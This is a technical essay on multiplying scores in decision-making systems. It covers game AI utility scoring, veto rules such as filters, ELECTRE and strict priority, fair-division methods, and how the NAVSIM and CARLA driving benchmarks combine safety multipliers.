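If the factors are independent chances of meeting necessary requirements, 0.328 is the right answer. But in a game, the number of factors may only reflect how finely the designer divided up the situation. If a designer replaces one weather factor of 0.8 with separate factors of 0.8 for temperature, wind and rain, the same weather contributes 0.512 instead of 0.8.

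In Mark's system, the best score a consideration can give is 1. An ordinary situation usually scores less, so each new consideration lowers the total. GAIA largely avoids this problem because a consideration that isn't relevant can return a multiplier of 1 and a bonus of 0, which leaves the weight unchanged.

A product's ranking of options also stops being independent of units when the options have different considerations. *Utility systems* gives the hypothetical example of an intern who converts all food temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A hot meal drops from 160 to 71, the score for eating it falls by more than half, and the characters begin to starve. Simply scaling all the temperatures down by the same factor would keep the meals in the same order but still have this effect, because the score for sleeping has no temperature factor and wouldn't shrink with the scores for eating.

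### The count correction

Utility Intelligence, a plugin for game developers, gives the example of nine factors of 0.9, whose product is only 0.387, and credits Mark's 2015 talk with a remedy that it calls the compensation factor. The open-source library big-brain has the same formula in its code. For a product $P$ of $n$ factors, big_brain's *scorers.rs* computes

$$P' = P + (1 - P)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)P$$

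Here $1 - P$ is the distance from a perfect score. The code multiplies it by $1 - 1/n$, which is 0 for a single factor and approaches 1 as factors are added. It then multiplies by $P$ again and adds the result to $P$. For the two options above, this gives

$$0.328 + 0.672 \times 0.8 \times 0.328 = 0.504$$
$$0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.755$$

The correction reduces the bias but does not remove it. The two-factor option scored 1.95 times as high as the other before the correction and scores 1.50 times as high after it. Since $(1 - P)(1 - 1/n)$ is always less than 1, the correction can never double a product, so it is too weak to help much when there are many factors. Twenty factors of 0.8 have a product of 0.012, and the correction raises it to 0.022.

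The correction never changes the ranking of options that have equally many factors. Let two such options have products $P$ and $Q$, with $P$ the larger, and write $m$ for $1 - 1/n$. Then

$$P' - Q' = (P - Q)\bigl[\,1 + m - m(P + Q)\,\bigr]$$

Neither product exceeds 1, so $P + Q$ is at most 2 and the bracket is at least $1 - m$, which is $1/n$. Both factors on the right are positive, so $P'$ is larger than $Q'$. A product of 0 also stays at 0, so every veto still applies.

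The correction is meant to change the ranking when options have different numbers of factors, and it can do so. An option with two factors of 0.6 has a product of 0.36, which is higher than the product for the option with five factors of 0.8. After the correction, the two-factor option scores 0.475 and the five-factor option scores 0.504.

The proof assumes that the program corrects the product after multiplying the factors, as big_brain does. Correcting each factor before multiplying can change which option wins. For example, an option with factors of 0.9 and 0.41 has a product of 0.369, which beats the 0.36 of an option with two factors of 0.6. If the program corrects the factors first, the totals are 0.502 and 0.518, and the second option wins. Utility Intelligence prints a function whose input is named "considerationScore", which could mean either a single factor or the product.

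Gates can also inflate the corrected score. Suppose an option has two factors of 0.8 and a designer adds three gates, all of which it passes. The product is still 0.64, but $n$ rises from 2 to 5, which raises the corrected score from 0.755 to 0.824. The option thus gains from having more conditions that could have ruled it out. A designer can prevent this by leaving gates out of $n$.

### The geometric mean and the minimum

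When the factors are equal, their number does not affect the geometric mean, so any number of factors of 0.8 gives 0.8. But penalties become weaker as the number of factors grows. A penalty multiplier of 0.1 caps the plain product at 0.1, however many other factors there are. In a geometric mean of ten factors, the same multiplier is raised to the power 1/10, so the cap is $0.1^{1/10} \approx 0.79$.

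| Factors | Plain product | Count correction | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| Five of 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.504 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| Nine of 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.598 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| Twenty of 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| One of 0.1 and nine of 1 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.794 | 0.1 |
| One of 0 and nine of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count correction keeps the penalty much closer to its original strength because it always less than doubles the product. If one factor is 0.1, the corrected score stays below 0.19 for any number of factors.

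The higher cap matters when an option with fewer factors is available. Under the geometric mean, an option with a single 0.1 and nine perfect scores beats an option with two factors of 0.75, by 0.79 to 0.75. It loses under the plain product, with 0.1 against 0.56, and under the count correction, with 0.18 against 0.69. Taking geometric means also changes the odds when the program picks at random in proportion to the scores, which designers often do to make characters less predictable, according to *Utility systems*. If one option has two factors of 0.9 and another has two factors of 0.6, their products are 0.81 and 0.36, so the program picks the better one 69% of the time. With geometric means, it does so 60% of the time.

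A designer might reasonably want two things at once. Passing an extra gate should change nothing, and a set of equal scores should have that same score as its total, however many there are. The plain product meets the first condition and the geometric mean meets the second. Only the minimum meets both, as long as raising a score never lowers the total. To see why, let $T(x, y)$ be the total for two scores, with $x$ no larger than $y$. The conditions say that $T(x, 1) = x$ and $T(x, x) = x$, so

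$$x = T(x, x) \le T(x, y) \le T(x, 1) = x$$

and the total must be the lower score. *Utility systems* mentions the minimum as an alternative to multiplying. A designer who wants trade-offs between positive scores can't use it, and has to give up at least part of one of the two conditions.

### Thresholds, early exits and tuning

A designer can also set big_brain to replace any total below a threshold with 0. The code applies the threshold after the count correction, which is off by default. With a threshold of 0.5, the option with five factors of 0.8 scores 0 without the correction and 0.504 with it, so the character can choose that option only if the correction is on. The threshold also lets a single low factor veto an option, and without the correction any factor below 0.5 does so. With the correction and five factors, an option can pass with one factor as low as 0.325 if the other four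 are 1.

The same library has a rule called AllOrNothing, which adds up the scores if each one reaches a threshold and otherwise returns 0. The code caps the total at 1. The documentation's example uses two considerations and a threshold of 0.8, so any two passing scores add up to at least 1.6 and are capped at 1, which gives a barely acceptable option the same score as a perfect one.

Multiplication can save computing time because a program can stop scoring an option at the first zero. Lewis (2018), in *Understanding Behavior Selection*, calls this short-circuiting and considers it crucial for performance in real simulations, where the program scores every combination of behaviour and target. Fetching the inputs is a large part of the work, and Intrinsic Algorithm's *Consideration* warns that the function that fetches them will be among the most frequently called.

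Suppose 50 villagers each consider ten behaviours towards 50 targets. That makes 25,000 combinations, and with eight considerations each, 200,000 scores. If the first consideration is a distance check that returns 0 for 90% of the combinations, the program computes only 25,000 + 2,500 × 7 = 42,500. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so the designer can put the cheapest and strictest gates first. And because no factor exceeds 1, a program that wants only the best option can also abandon one as soon as its running product falls below the best complete score so far. (With the count correction, it has to correct the running product before comparing.)

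Lewis nevertheless left the early exit out of Curvature, a tool for learning and experimenting with this kind of AI. A program that stops at the first zero never computes the remaining scores, and Lewis found it more useful for designers to see all of them. With the early exit, a designer who fixed one zero would have to run the simulation again to discover the next.

Lewis also argues against shortlisting targets before scoring them. If separate code picks three targets and the considerations then veto all three, the character does nothing, even though a suitable fourth target is visible. Including the eligibility rules as factors in the product avoids this, but the system must then score every target.

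Adding a consideration to an existing action may let another action overtake it, even with the count correction. For example, adding a third factor of 0.8 to an option that has two lowers its score from 0.755 to 0.679. The EcsRx documentation is therefore too optimistic in stating that designers can add considerations without any concern because all the scores lie between 0 and 1. Dill and colleagues handle tuning through shared conventions. An option that should be twice as likely as the default gets a weight of 2, ordinary options have ranks between −5 and 5, and a rank of 1,000,000 is reserved for reactions the character can't control, such as stumbling backwards. Someone debugging then knows roughly what an unfamiliar value should mean.

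Characters that decide many times a second may also switch back and forth between two actions and finish neither. *Utility systems* recommends adding a small bonus to the score of the current action. If the program adds the bonus after multiplying, the bonus can override a veto. An action that has become impossible has a product of 0, but a bonus of 0.05 puts it ahead of every alternative that scores less than 0.05. If the program instead multiplies the current action's score by 1.1, a score of 0 stays 0. GAIA raises the current option's rank, but the veto still works because GAIA removes options with a weight of 0 before comparing ranks.

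## Vetoes without multiplication, and choices where every option is vetoed

A designer who only wants to rule options out, as a multiplier of 0 does in GAIA, doesn't need to multiply scores. Several other rules also let one consideration veto an option. They differ in how they treat near-misses and in whether a large gain on another consideration can override the veto.

### Filters and large penalties

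An online textbook on TeachBooks defines the best choice as the option with the highest overall rating among those that meet every veto criterion. This is a hard filter followed by a weighted sum. More speed cannot restore a route the filter has removed, but a route that barely passes gets no extra penalty. With a safety threshold of 0.35, route C just passes and wins. If its safety score were 0.349, the robot would take route B instead. The same change lowers C's product only from 0.2205 to 0.2199, which is still above B's 0.216.

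Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, give a reason to prefer a limit to a trade-off. Many people refuse on principle to put a price on a human life. They may still accept that a rescue programme has run out of money, which treats the budget as a limit without implying that one more life is worth a particular sum.

A weighted sum can imitate a filter by subtracting a large penalty $M$ from any option that breaches a threshold. The average of the robot's scores lies between 0 and 1, so any $M$ above 1 puts every breaching route below every route that passes. This works only if the possible gains are smaller than the penalty. If the robot gets one point per delivery and $M$ is 100, driving through a crowd scores higher than avoiding it once doing so allows 101 extra deliveries.

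If $M$ is enormous, though, all the penalised options tie. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, subtracting 100 million from any score between 0 and 1 gives exactly −100 million.

### Strict priority and the minimum

Under strict priority, or lexicographic order, the robot compares routes on the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties, much as GAIA does with its ranks. If safety comes first, the robot takes route B. The designer only has to put the considerations in order, and no gain on a lower consideration can make up for a loss on a higher one.

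The drawback is that even a tiny difference in safety decides the choice. A route with a safety score of 0.601 would beat B even if it scored 0.01 on speed and battery. This is especially awkward when every action carries some risk. Designers can soften the rule by sorting safety scores into a few broad levels and ranking the routes within each level by a weighted sum. With two levels, this gives the same choice as a filter, but it also ranks the options when none of them passes the filter.

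A large enough weight can reproduce strict priority if the scores come in fixed steps. For example, when safety moves in steps of 0.01, and speed and battery together add at most 2, any safety weight above 200 is enough. No finite weight is enough if safety scores can be arbitrarily close together.

The minimum also picks route B. It requires scores comparable across considerations, but no weights or thresholds, and it penalizes near-misses heavily. Wierzbicki and colleagues also describe a softer version, which weights each option's scores, from worst to best, by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The totals are 0.525 for B, 0.463 for C and 0.375 for A. Route A, through the crowd, comes last, but it would still beat a route that scored 0.4 on everything, so this version no longer has a veto.

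### Veto thresholds in ELECTRE

ELECTRE is a family of methods that operations researchers have been developing since the 1960s. The methods compare options in pairs instead of giving each one a total. As Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, explain, option $a$ "outranks" option $b$, meaning that it is at least as good, if it passes two tests:

- The considerations on which $a$ is at least roughly as good as $b$ carry a large enough share of the weight.
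- On no consideration does $b$ beat $a$ by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

Suppose the robot gives its three considerations equal weight, ignores differences of up to 0.15, requires 60% of the weight, and has a veto threshold of 0.3 on safety alone. Route A is better than C on speed and battery, which carry two thirds of the weight, but C is 0.35 better on safety, so A cannot outrank C. C outranks A because it is safer and only slightly slower. B and C outrank each other, so they count as equally good. A and B are incomparable because the veto stops A from outranking B, and B is ahead on only one of the three considerations. The robot still needs a way to choose between B and C.

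This veto depends on the gap between two options, whereas a zero in a product depends on one option alone. If the threshold were 0.5, A and C would outrank each other and so count as equally good, even though A runs through the crowd.

Figueira and colleagues illustrate the veto with two options that score (9.5, 9.5, 8.1, 5.4) and (8.3, 8.3, 7.3, 8.5). With equal weights, the first has the higher weighted sum, 8.125 to 8.100. A veto threshold of 3 stops it from outranking the second, because it is 3.1 behind on the last consideration. Multiplying the scores puts the second option ahead, about 4,275 to 3,948, without any threshold.

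One version, ELECTRE III, penalises near-misses, and it does so by multiplying. Let $c$ be the share of the weight in favour of $a$ outranking $b$. For each consideration, let $d_j$ rise from 0 to 1 as $b$'s lead grows from a noticeable difference to the veto threshold. The credibility of the claim that $a$ outranks $b$ is then

$$\sigma = c \prod_{j:\, d_j > c} \frac{1 - d_j}{1 - c}$$

If any $d_j$ reaches 1, the credibility is 0, regardless of the other considerations. If opposition on safety starts at 0.15 and becomes a veto at 0.4, then $d$ is 0.8 for the claim that A outranks C, and the credibility falls from 0.667 to 0.4.

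ELECTRE doesn't score options, can leave them incomparable, and can produce cycles in which each option outranks the next. Most versions can also reverse the order of two options when a third is added. Figueira and colleagues reply that such a reversal shows the comparison was never robust. This is a fair answer for a committee that wants to understand its choices, but a program that must act several times a second needs a single winner.

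### Constraints with a price on violations

A designer can also set a minimum safety score and penalise options in proportion to how far they fall below it. If the robot maximises the average of its speed and battery scores, minus $\lambda$ times any shortfall of safety below 0.5, the totals are $1 - 0.5\lambda$ for A, 0.6 for B and $0.8 - 0.15\lambda$ for C. A wins when $\lambda$ is below about 0.57, C wins from there to about 1.33, and B wins above that.

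At any fixed penalty weight, a large enough gain in the other scores can outweigh a small enough breach of the safety limit. A route with perfect speed and battery scores and a safety score of 0.49 beats B at any penalty weight below 40. An algorithm can enforce the limit by raising the weight until the winning route complies, but the weight it needs depends on the routes available.

Some algorithms enforce such limits only on average, so they don't veto an option that violates the limit and can still choose it some of the time. If only A and B are open and safety must average 0.5, the robot does best by driving through the crowd on one trip in six. Its average safety score is then $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.6 = 0.5$, and its average speed and battery scores rise from 0.6 to 0.667.

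| Rule | What the designer must set | Effect of a near-miss | Can gains elsewhere buy off the veto? | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | True zeros and exponents | Lowers the total more steeply near zero | No, but they can offset any positive score | C |
| Filter, then weighted sum | Thresholds and weights | No extra penalty | No | C or B, depending on the threshold |
| Large penalty | Thresholds, weights and penalty | No extra penalty | Only if they can exceed the penalty | Usually as for the filter |
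| Strict priority | Order of considerations | Any difference is decisive | No | B |
| Minimum | Comparable scales | The worst score is the total | No | B |
| ELECTRE III | Weights and several thresholds | Reduces credibility | No, once the gap exceeds the veto threshold | Depends on the thresholds |
| Price on violations | Limit, weights and price | Costs in proportion to the shortfall | Yes, at a fixed price | A, C or B, depending on the price |

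### When every option has a zero

The more considerations can veto an option, the more often every option is vetoed. If each of ten considerations independently vetoes a fifth of all options, an option passes all ten with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. In a list of five options, all five are then vetoed 57% of the time. When that happens, a filter returns an empty list, and a product ties every option at zero.

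Suppose a fallen tree blocks all three of the robot's usual routes. The robot has a fourth factor, permission, which is a gate that equals 0 on private land. Route H is a long, slow detour across the edge of someone's lawn. Route J goes through a crowd in the street, and route K goes through a party on the lawn. The simplest way to rank these routes is to replace each zero with a small positive number, called a floor.

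| Route | Speed | Battery | Safety | Permission | Product | With a floor of 0.01 | With a floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (lawn) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| J (crowd) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| K (party) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Without a floor, all three products are 0. A program that picks the first tied option might trespass on a lawn or run people over, depending on the order of its list. J also ties with K, which violates Strong Pareto because J is better on permission and no worse on anything else.

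With a floor, J beats K, but the order of H and K depends on the size of the floor. H has one zero and K has two, so a floor of $\varepsilon$ gives them totals of $0.05\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$. H is ahead when the floor is below 0.05, and K is ahead when it is between 0.05 and 0.2. J, the route through the crowd, comes first at both floors in the table.

A floor also weakens the veto when acceptable options exist. With a floor of 0.01, J beats a permitted route that scores 0.2 on each of speed, battery and safety, for a product of 0.008. J loses to that route if the floor is lowered to 0.001.

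### Adding a constant to every factor

Some researchers add a constant to every factor, not only to the zeros. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, study how a group should choose projects that everyone shares. To make the product of people's utilities less sensitive to zeros, they maximise

$$\sum_i \ln(\ell + u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $\ell$ is the constant. In *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021), a similar constant represents a small utility that each person has at the start.

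One of Fain and colleagues' examples shows how much the constant can matter. With ten issues, it has twenty people and two possible decisions on each issue. Ten individualists each care about a different issue, and get a utility of 1 if the first decision wins there and 0 otherwise. The other ten form a bloc, and each of them gets 1 from every issue on which the second decision wins and 0.1 from every other issue.

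| Constant $\ell$ | Issues the bloc wins | Individualists left with nothing | Utility of each bloc member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The plain product gives everyone a utility of 1, because each individualist has a veto. Fain and colleagues argue that the last row is fairer, since half the group agrees on what it wants and the other half doesn't. Someone who thinks nobody should leave with nothing would prefer the first row. Fain and colleagues prove that $\ell = 1$ meets their standard of fairness to groups for one class of problems. For another class they use a larger constant, and for a third they show that no fixed constant works.

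### Counting the zeros first

Another repair is to keep only the options with the fewest zeros, then compare their products. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, use it to divide indivisible goods such as jewellery or furniture, and the website Spliddit has run their method since 2016. The method first finds the largest group of people who can all get something they value, then maximises the product of their utilities.

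*Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) gives a small example where the plain product fails. Three people are dividing three goods, and the first two want only the first good. One of them must end up with nothing they want, so every division has a product of 0, even one that gives the other two goods to people who don't want them. The two-step rule gives the first good to one of the first two people and the rest to the third.

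Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the result is always Pareto optimal, which means that no other division makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Helping someone outside the chosen group without hurting anyone else would make the group larger, but it is already as large as possible. Doing the same for someone inside the group would raise the group's product, which the method has already maximised.

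An algorithm in *Dividing Good and Better Items Among Agents with Bivalued Submodular Valuations* (2023) implements this priority with a large number. It measures the gain from giving someone an item by the ratio of their new utility to their old one, but if they have nothing yet, it multiplies the item's value by "a very large positive number" instead.

Counting zeros eliminates the robot's route K, which has two, and leaves H and J, which have one each. If the program then compares the products of their nonzero factors, J wins by 1 to 0.05 and the robot drives into the crowd. This comparison also depends on units, because the two products contain different factors. If the designer scored safety out of 100, H's product would be 5 and H would win.

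Caragiannis and colleagues avoid comparing groups of the same size, because their guarantees hold whichever group the method picks. That is reasonable when the groups consist of people with equal claims, but for the robot, choosing between the groups means choosing between trespassing and hurting someone.

### Ranking the vetoed options by severity

A common floor and a count both fail because the two breaches have the same score. Wierzbicki and colleagues' method breaks ties under the minimum by comparing the second-worst scores and then the third-worst, and it also picks J. The scores show that H fails on permission and J fails on safety, but not which failure is worse.

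The designer therefore has to supply that information. One way is strict priority, which picks H if safety ranks above permission. Separate floors can also work. With floors of 0.0001 for safety and 0.1 for permission, the totals are 0.005 for H, 0.0001 for J and 0.00001 for K. The designer could also add a second ranking by expected damage, which might be €20 for a flattened lawn and far more for an injured pedestrian.

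The program should use the separate floors or the second ranking only when every option has a product of 0. Otherwise H, at 0.005, would beat a permitted route with a product of 0.004 (0.1 for speed and 0.2 each for battery and safety).

### Stopping as the default action

The robot can often avoid all three bad routes by stopping, but its scoring rule may veto that too. A stationary robot scores perfectly on battery, safety and permission but 0 on speed, so its product is 0. With a common floor, stopping ties with driving through the crowd. The designer has to keep stopping out of the ranking and make it the default whenever no option has a positive product. The default also has to be safe, so a robot standing on a level crossing still needs a second ranking.

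*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner facing a sufficiently complex crowd judges all forward paths unsafe, and the robot halts or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Performance can suffer well before the robot stops completely. According to *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), one study found that performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in another the robot did not literally freeze until the density reached 0.55.

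Some remedies leave the formula for combining scores unchanged. The 2015 article argues that robots should expect people to make room for them, so that fewer paths count as unsafe. The method in *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians might leave the robot without a safe velocity, and steers the robot away from the area around them in advance.

In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) measured the problem in a simulated 3-by-3-metre arena. One of the methods they tested, ORCA, uses geometry to find collision-free velocities, and it was given every pedestrian's exact position and velocity. As the number of pedestrians rose from 11 to 21, the share of trips on which it reached the goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and it spent more of its time frozen.

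Zhang and colleagues also trained robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, so they added a smaller, graded penalty for getting too close to people. With 21 pedestrians, the success rate was 79.6% with the ordinary rewards, which included a collision penalty, and 80.4% when the proximity penalty was added. It rose to 86.4% only when they also reduced the proximity penalty as more people surrounded the robot. Without that scaling, each additional pedestrian nearby adds to the total penalty.

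## Safety multipliers in driving scores

Two public benchmarks for driving software use multiplication to give each drive a single score. NAVSIM scores a four-second manoeuvre and uses gates for the worst failures. CARLA, a driving simulator, scores a whole route, and until 2025 each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed penalty.

### Scoring one manoeuvre

*NAVSIM* (2024) takes its scenes from recordings of real traffic. A planner receives camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a trajectory, the path the car will follow for the next four seconds. The benchmark simulates this trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and then computes five subscores:

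- No at-fault collision (NC) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- Drivable-area compliance (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the road, and 1 otherwise.
- Ego progress (EP) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover.
- Time to collision (TTC) is 0 if the car ever gets so close to another vehicle that it would soon hit it by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
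- Comfort (C) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within limits.

The first two multiply a weighted average of the other three:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

PDMS stands for Predictive Driver Model Score, after the family of planners to which PDM-Closed belongs.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane. One trajectory goes around it over the pavement at full speed. Its weighted average is $(5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 1$, but it leaves the drivable area, so its score is $1 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$. A second trajectory gets too close behind the van and makes a fifth of the possible progress. Its weighted average is $(1 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.25$, and it passes both gates, so its score is 0.25. If the benchmark instead took a weighted average of all five subscores, with a weight of 5 for each gate, the first trajectory would score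 higher, at 17/22 against 13/22.

| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Weighted average | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing over the pavement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close up behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pass the van and hit a traffic cone | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brake gently and stop well short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

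The penalty multiplier for hitting the cone halves the trajectory's score, whereas a gate would set it to zero. The trajectory still scores higher than one that hits nothing but follows too closely.

In the last row, a car that stops safely and comfortably still gets 7/12 of the maximum because progress is inside the weighted average. That is more than any trajectory with a collision can get. The delivery robot scored 0 for standing still because its speed score was a factor in the product. The planner's trajectories can still all tie at 0, as the robot's routes did, if every one of them fails a gate.

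The weights inside the average seem to matter less than the safety multipliers. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in a 2024 competition kept their ranks when all three weights were made equal.

### Vetoes in an average over many scenes

The benchmark scores each scene separately and then averages the scores over about 12,000 scenes, so a zero vetoes the trajectory in that scene without disqualifying the planner. A planner that crashes in 10% of scenes and is perfect in the rest averages 0.9, which beats a planner that never crashes and scores 0.85 in every scene.

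*Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that its planner, DrivoR, averages 94.6 out of 100, almost level with the 94.8 that *NAVSIM* reports for human drivers. For avoiding at-fault collisions, DrivoR averages 99.1 and humans average 100. DrivoR's score means that it has an at-fault collision in 0.9% to 1.8% of scenes, depending on how many of the collisions are with static objects. It makes up for most of this difference with progress, where it scores 91.6 and humans score 87.5.

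Human drivers have a perfect safety record partly because the benchmark excluded every scene in which the human scored below 0.8. A driver who fails a gate or the time-to-collision test can't reach that score. Humans score only 87.5 on progress because they are measured against PDM-Closed, which is given the exact position of everything around it and usually gets further in four seconds than a person does. A planner can therefore gain points relative to human drivers by driving faster.

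*S2Planner* (2026) warns readers not to put the averaged subscores back into the formula. For TransFuser, a neural network that combines camera images and laser scans, doing so would give 80.1, but the published score is 84.0. The average of a product exceeds the product of the averages when the factors tend to be low in the same scenes. A car that leaves the road often does badly on other subscores too, and once the total for a scene is 0, further failures there cannot lower it.

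*NAVSIM* also checked the score against longer simulations in which the planner keeps making new decisions. Across 151 planners, PDMS agreed with those results better than a score based on distance from the human driver's path. A high PDMS doesn't guarantee good driving over a longer period, because the score covers only four seconds, which leaves little time for small errors to build up.

### More gates, and a filter based on human drivers

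*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2 of the benchmark. It has four gates, including new ones for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The direction gate, like the collision gate, can also take the value 0.5. The weighted average now has five terms. Progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two kinds of comfort each have a weight of 2.

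More gates mean more chances to veto a sensible trajectory. Suppose a lorry has parked in the car's lane and the only way past is through the empty oncoming lane. A trajectory that goes round the lorry scores 0 for direction, so its total is 0. One that waits behind the lorry loses only the points for progress and scores 11/16, or 0.69.

Cao and colleagues therefore compare each trajectory with what the human driver did in the same scene. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) states that a subscore becomes 1 whenever the human's trajectory also violated it. If the human went round the lorry, the direction gate and the lane-keeping term both become 1 for every trajectory. Going round then scores 1 and beats waiting. The filter also removes vetoes caused by data errors, such as a badly drawn road edge.

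The filter depends only on which rule the human broke, not on how badly or why. If the human crossed a junction just after the light turned red, a trajectory that crosses two seconds later also passes the traffic-light gate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since people don't always drive safely. A safer version might excuse a violation only if it is no worse than the human's, for instance by comparing how far each car strayed into the oncoming lane.

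Turning on the filter raises scores, so results from before and after the change are not comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from the earlier code with an asterisk for this reason.

Version 2 also tests whether a planner can recover from small errors. After scoring the first trajectory, the benchmark scores the planner again in artificial scenes that start near the point where the first trajectory might end. It averages these scores, giving most weight to the scenes closest to the actual endpoint, and multiplies the result by the first score. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.8 in the second gets 0.72 overall.

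Multiplying the stages makes sense for the gates, because an eight-second drive is free of collisions only if both halves are. It makes less sense for the weighted average. Two clean halves that each score 0.8 have a product of 0.64, although the whole drive was no worse than either half. Cao and colleagues tried a hybrid that avoids this problem by multiplying the gates and averaging the rest. They compared scores from full multiplication, the hybrid and a plain average of the two stages with results from eight-second interactive simulations of 83 planners. Full multiplication agreed best with the simulations, with a correlation of 0.89. They suggest that this is because most subscores can only be 0 or 1. Totals that are uniformly too low don't lower a correlation, so the test doesn't show that 0.64 describes the example drive better than 0.8.

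### Planners that use the score themselves

PDM-Closed generates a set of candidate trajectories, computes a score of this type for each and follows the one that scores highest. It can compute these scores because the simulator provides the location of every object. A camera-based planner has to predict the subscores instead.

Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 competition, extended TransFuser with a network that predicts the subscores of many sampled trajectories. It chose among them by combining these predictions with a measure of how human each trajectory looked. It scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, against 83.9 for TransFuser. A predicted safety multiplier is rarely exactly 0, so such a planner steeply penalizes trajectories that are likely to cause collisions rather than strictly vetoing them.

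The March 2026 leaderboard for version 2, which Cao and colleagues publish, shows how much the gates reward caution. ZTRS, a 2025 planner that learns to score trajectories without imitating people, makes much less progress than RAP, another planner from that year, but passes the gates more often:

| | RAP, first stage | ZTRS, first stage | RAP, second stage | ZTRS, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
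| No at-fault collision | 97.1 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 91.1 |
| Drivable area | 94.4 | 97.5 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Progress | 83.8 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The overall scores are 39.6 for RAP, 48.1 for ZTRS, 54.5 for DrivoR, and 56.6 for PDM-Closed, which has perfect information about the scene.

*FlowR2A* (2026) also trains its planner with a reward built from the same score that it later uses for evaluation. The reward gives the planner direct feedback on collisions and road edges, which a planner that only imitates human paths doesn't get. But the reward also carries over any fault in the score, including its bias toward driving faster than people do.

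### A penalty for every infraction

In CARLA, the car drives a route through a simulated town and meets difficult situations on the way, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as

$$\text{DS} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty for each one. The penalties are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

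A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 35$. None of the penalties is 0, so no infraction is a veto. Hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as leaving half the route undriven, and slightly less than running two red lights, which multiplies the score by 0.49.

The number of factors in this product grows with the distance driven. The same problem arises when a game character's options have different numbers of considerations, but here the car can affect the number by stopping earlier or later.

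### Why stopping early paid

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping raises the score. Let the route be $L$ kilometres long and let the car complete a fraction $x$ of it. Suppose its infractions multiply the score by a constant factor $I$ per kilometre. After $xL$ kilometres the driving score is

$$\text{DS}(x) = 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

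The derivative is $100\,I^{xL}(1 + xL \ln I)$. Since $\ln I$ is negative, it is positive at first and falls to zero at

$$x^* = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

Each extra metre adds a smaller percentage to the completed distance than the one before, while the percentage lost to infractions stays the same. The score peaks when the two percentages are equal. The best stopping point is $-1/\ln I$ kilometres into the route, whatever the route's length, and by then the penalty has fallen to $1/e$, or about 0.37.

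Stopping early raises the score if $x^*$ is below 1, that is, if $I$ is below $e^{-1/L}$. Zimmerlin and colleagues use 10.295 km for $L$, which gives a threshold of 0.907. A car that hits another vehicle once every five kilometres has an $I$ of $0.6^{1/5} = 0.903$, so it scores highest by stopping just before the end. They estimate $I$ at 0.43 for their own planner, TransFuser++, which would therefore score highest, at 4.2, by stopping after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route. If it drove the whole route at that rate, it would score 0.017.

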